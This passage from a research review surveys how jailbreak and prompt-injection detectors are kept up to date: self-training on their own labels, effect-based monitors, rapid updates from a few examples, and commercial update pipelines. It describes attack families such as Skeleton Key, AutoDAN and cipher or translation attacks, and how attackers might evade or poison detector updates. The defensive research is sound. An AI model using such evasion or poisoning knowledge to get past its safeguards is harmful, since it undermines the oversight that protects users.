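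About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where people posted reusable templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 templates and their votes from archived copies of the site, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an even chance of favouring the templates with the most votes, as a casual user might, or those gaining votes fastest. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and were checked by hand. Almost every jailbreak was paired with a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

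Piet and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data and did not update it afterwards. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Its performance declined much less than Fomin found when testing on whole datasets held out of training. The repeated templates probably help the detector, since 76 templates supply 3,000 prompts and popular ones stay in circulation for months.

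### Training on the detector's own labels

Having people label every new prompt each week would be very expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, which needs human labels only at the start.

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the operator trains a detector on them.
2. During the next week, the detector labels every prompt that arrives.
3. The operator adds those prompts to the training data, treats the detector's labels as correct, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.
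4. The new detector labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

A detector can learn from its own answers as long as nearly all of them are correct. Suppose harmless prompts score 0, jailbreaks score 10 and the cutoff is 5. If the jailbreaks' scores drop by one point a week, they reach 4 after six weeks and a fixed detector misses them all. Suppose instead that the operator resets the cutoff every week to halfway between the two groups the detector has just labelled. By the sixth week the cutoff has fallen to 2.5, so the detector still catches them. But if the scores drop from 10 to 4 in a single week, the detector labels the jailbreaks harmless, and the next detector learns from those wrong labels.

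In the real data the change was slow enough. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught over the whole period after the first month.

| Detector | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs, both the fixed and the self-trained detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms at the stricter setting. The self-trained detector would miss 3 attacks and the fixed one 42. About half of all alarms would be correct, a far higher share than for most detectors in this report. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, though, because it corresponds to only about 20 benign prompts in the dataset.

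By the last month, the fixed detector caught only 94.5% of jailbreaks at the stricter setting. The self-trained detector caught 99.7%, even with monthly instead of weekly retraining.

### When self-training fails

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains why the size of each step matters. If the data shift slightly at each of T steps, and the classifier's original error is α₀, then its error after T rounds of self-training is at most

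e<sup>cT</sup> α₀

for some constant c. With no intermediate steps to learn from, accuracy on the final data can fall to zero. The bound is not very comforting even for slow change. If the limit doubles at each step, an error of 0.1% could pass 50% after nine steps. The paper also constructs a case where the error really does grow exponentially, however many unlabelled examples the classifier sees. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much better bound under weaker assumptions, but it still depends on how far apart consecutive sets of data are.

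Piet and colleagues' detector went through roughly 40 weekly updates without errors building up like this. It did worse when people labelled only the first week of data. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught by detectors that started from that single week.

| Retraining | 1% false positive rate | 0.3% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8 | 99.8 |
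| Weekly, own labels | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Monthly, own labels | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| Every two months, own labels | 96.3 | 95.5 |

Self-training did half a percentage point worse than leaving the detector alone at a 1% false positive rate, but weekly self-training still did better at 0.3%. The researchers ran these tests only once, and the fixed detector's results in the main experiment had a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the loss at 1% could be chance. The gap between training on human labels and training on the detector's own labels is more convincing. The detector evidently didn't learn enough about jailbreaks from a week of data to produce reliable labels.

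Attempts to save computing time also hurt detection. When the operator starts with a month of labels but retrains each week on only the half of the prompts that the detector is least sure about, detection at a 1% false positive rate falls from 99.8% to 97.8%. With only the least certain tenth, it falls to 96.8%, below the fixed detector. The detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about, so this selection probably concentrates its mistakes. Another way to save computing time was to freeze the language model and retrain only its final layer. With that design, self-training lowered detection from 96.4% to 95.6%, although human labels raised it to 99.9%.

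All these results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or try to evade it. The dataset also leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages and jailbreaks that work for only one request. An attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until the detector passes it would add wrong labels to the training data each time.

### Recognising jailbreaks or recognising sources

Nearly all the jailbreaks came from jailbreak sites and forums, while the benign prompts came from WildChat. A detector might therefore do well partly by recognising the style of a source, as Fomin's results suggest other detectors do. Piet and colleagues don't test this inference. If it is right, self-training would also look safer than it is. The detector's own labels could stay correct as the templates changed because the style of each source stayed much the same, which doesn't apply to real traffic.

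The source of the text can't fully explain this, because the fixed detector got worse although the sources stayed the same. The researchers also found 54 jailbreaks in WildChat, so the separation wasn't quite complete. PromptGuard, an existing detector from Meta, caught only 86.9% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. This result fits the suspicion, but a small general detector might do worse on this data anyway.

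Running the detector on harmless posts from the same forums as the jailbreaks would be a useful check. Piet and colleagues had such posts but reasonably discarded them, because prompts about role-play and world-building don't represent ordinary chatbot use.

### Judging a prompt by its effect

Self-training can't be expected to find a completely new kind of jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues added a monitor that doesn't depend on what a prompt looks like. It examines prompts that have already drawn a harmful response. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request, and the monitor tests whether that part also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. If the reusable part works for several kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

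The monitor needs no training, and its performance didn't decline over the ten months. It still relies on some knowledge of attacks, because the researchers used well-known jailbreaks to choose the test requests. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector, but many of the attempts it missed had failed anyway. It missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output.

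The monitor did much better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful output, the monitor caught 79% of those with optimised suffixes, while the self-trained detector caught 14%. For AutoDAN, the other attack, the figures were 51% and 10%. Without the monitor, self-training would have labelled most of these attacks harmless and trained the next detector on those labels.

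The monitor waits for a harmful response, so it is more useful for discovering attacks than for blocking them. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could review the prompts it flags and add new jailbreaks to the detector's training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, those analysts would still have to read about 10,000 harmless prompts for every million. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects new examples with less effort by storing any jailbreak that its prompt check missed but its response check caught.

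### Updating from a few examples

A detector may need very few examples of a new attack to learn to catch it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. Like DAT's generated prompts, these variations gave the defender far more training data than anyone had collected. The researchers trained an existing safety classifier on the variations together with ordinary prompts.

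The classifier reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% across three protected models for new prompts using the same strategies, and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. An alternative defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. Generating more variations of each example greatly improved the classifier.

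The 24 examples that Akhi added to a prompt-injection classifier's training data also helped it detect attacks with different phrasings and encodings. In a separate run, Akhi drew the examples from only some of the phrasings and encodings in the dataset and tested the classifier on attacks that used none of them. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the classifier caught every attack. In the main test, using 48 or 120 examples instead of 24 brought no further gain.

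The updated classifier did poorly on harmless text in the same formats. It flagged most harmless encoded prompts, as described earlier, and 64.7% of harmless prompts split into pieces, up from 23.3% before the update. Released detectors can have the same fault. ProtectAI-v2 caught 98% of the malicious encoded prompts in this test but also flagged 88% of the harmless ones.

Many studies wouldn't detect this problem. Peng and colleagues found little increase in refusals, but they measured it on ordinary conversations. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, also used ordinary prompts. Their small detector flags prompts whose features lie far from its training data, then trains on the flagged jailbreaks one at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates per attack, and its F1 on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But those prompts were in plain English,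 while the attacks included ciphers, code and Zulu. The study didn't check whether the updated detector still accepted harmless questions in Zulu.

### Pairing each attack with harmless text

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an update system that addresses this problem. The system has run behind a commercial detector from the security company Sangfor since April 2026.

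1. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples with a description.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half harmless. For a new style of jailbreak, the harmless half uses the same style. For a new harmful subject such as gambling, it covers the same subject with a legitimate request.
3. The current detector classifies the new texts. The system keeps all those it gets wrong or is unsure of, and only some of the easy ones.
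4. The system trains a fresh detector on these texts and those kept from all earlier rounds, and releases it if it passes tests on both new and old threats.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

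Training on harmless examples as well as attacks greatly reduced false alarms. Before its update for role-play jailbreaks, the detector caught 97% of them but wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. Afterwards it caught 98% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. For gambling, detection rose from 43% to 99%, while the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. An update can therefore cover another attack and reduce false alarms, provided the training texts include both attacks and harmless examples.

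The published results also show that updating the detector for one threat did little to help it detect the next. The table gives the detector's F1 on six threats, in the order the system dealt with them.

| Threat | Original detector | After all earlier updates | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 0.73 | – | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
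| Misinformation about physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

For the last five threats, the earlier updates together raised F1 by an average of 7 points, and the threat's own update raised it by another 36. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of earlier updates, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the detector in use at the time, which excluded any attack an earlier update had already stopped. Still, after five updates the detector remained weak against mathematical symbols until somebody supplied examples of them.

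The 16 to 24 hours also begin only when staff confirm the threat, which someone first has to notice. If the attack is rare, collecting 30 examples may take a long time. Ming and colleagues use a novelty score to help find new subjects, but they look for new jailbreak styles through customer reports, internal testing, research papers and security forums. An automatic trigger can miss a threat altogether. In tests, AdaptiveGuard's novelty check never fired on the two kinds of misinformation because those prompts looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to detect them.

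### Updating without retraining a detector

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that can be updated without retraining. It stores harmful requests with safe replies, finds the few most similar to an incoming prompt, and shows them to the language model before it answers. To cover a new attack, the operator adds examples of it to the store. With 100 examples of each attack, the average attack success rate across three small models fell from 13.3% to 0% for requests translated into Marathi, and from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing.

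This is faster than training, and the same store can serve several models. But Skeleton Key still succeeded a third of the time on one of the three models. In a speed test, the extra examples raised total processing time by about two thirds. The researchers checked that the models could still answer questions about code, mathematics and general knowledge, but they didn't test harmless prompts that resemble the stored attacks.

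The operator can also update the protected model itself. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) trained a model on nine kinds of prompt injection in sequence. Each round mixed in stored examples of earlier attacks, favouring those the model currently handled worst. The average attack success rate was 3.5%, compared with 16.3% when the stored examples were chosen at random. Three existing defences updated on the same sequence all became worse at stopping earlier attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they added suffix attacks to a jailbreak detector's stored examples.

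COPA provides some evidence that repeated updates can help with unseen attacks. In three tests, attacks missing from its training sequence, including strings optimised by gradient, succeeded less than 6% of the time. Their success rate against the undefended model reached 74% in the hardest test. The defended model also answered exam questions as well as before, but that doesn't show whether it still follows legitimate instructions that resemble an injection.

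### Who checks the new training data

A detector trained on live traffic learns partly from text that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can corrupt the rapid-response process so that the updated classifier flags harmless prompts or misses jailbreaks. Good test results after an update don't rule this out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise warns that better detection doesn't show whether the training inputs were safe.

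Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues have staff confirm the threat and its examples at the start of every round, before the system generates anything from them. Piet and colleagues' self-training has no such check after the first month, which is why it costs so little to run. An operator could keep most of that saving by having people review a sample of each week's labels, especially prompts on which the detector and the monitor disagree.
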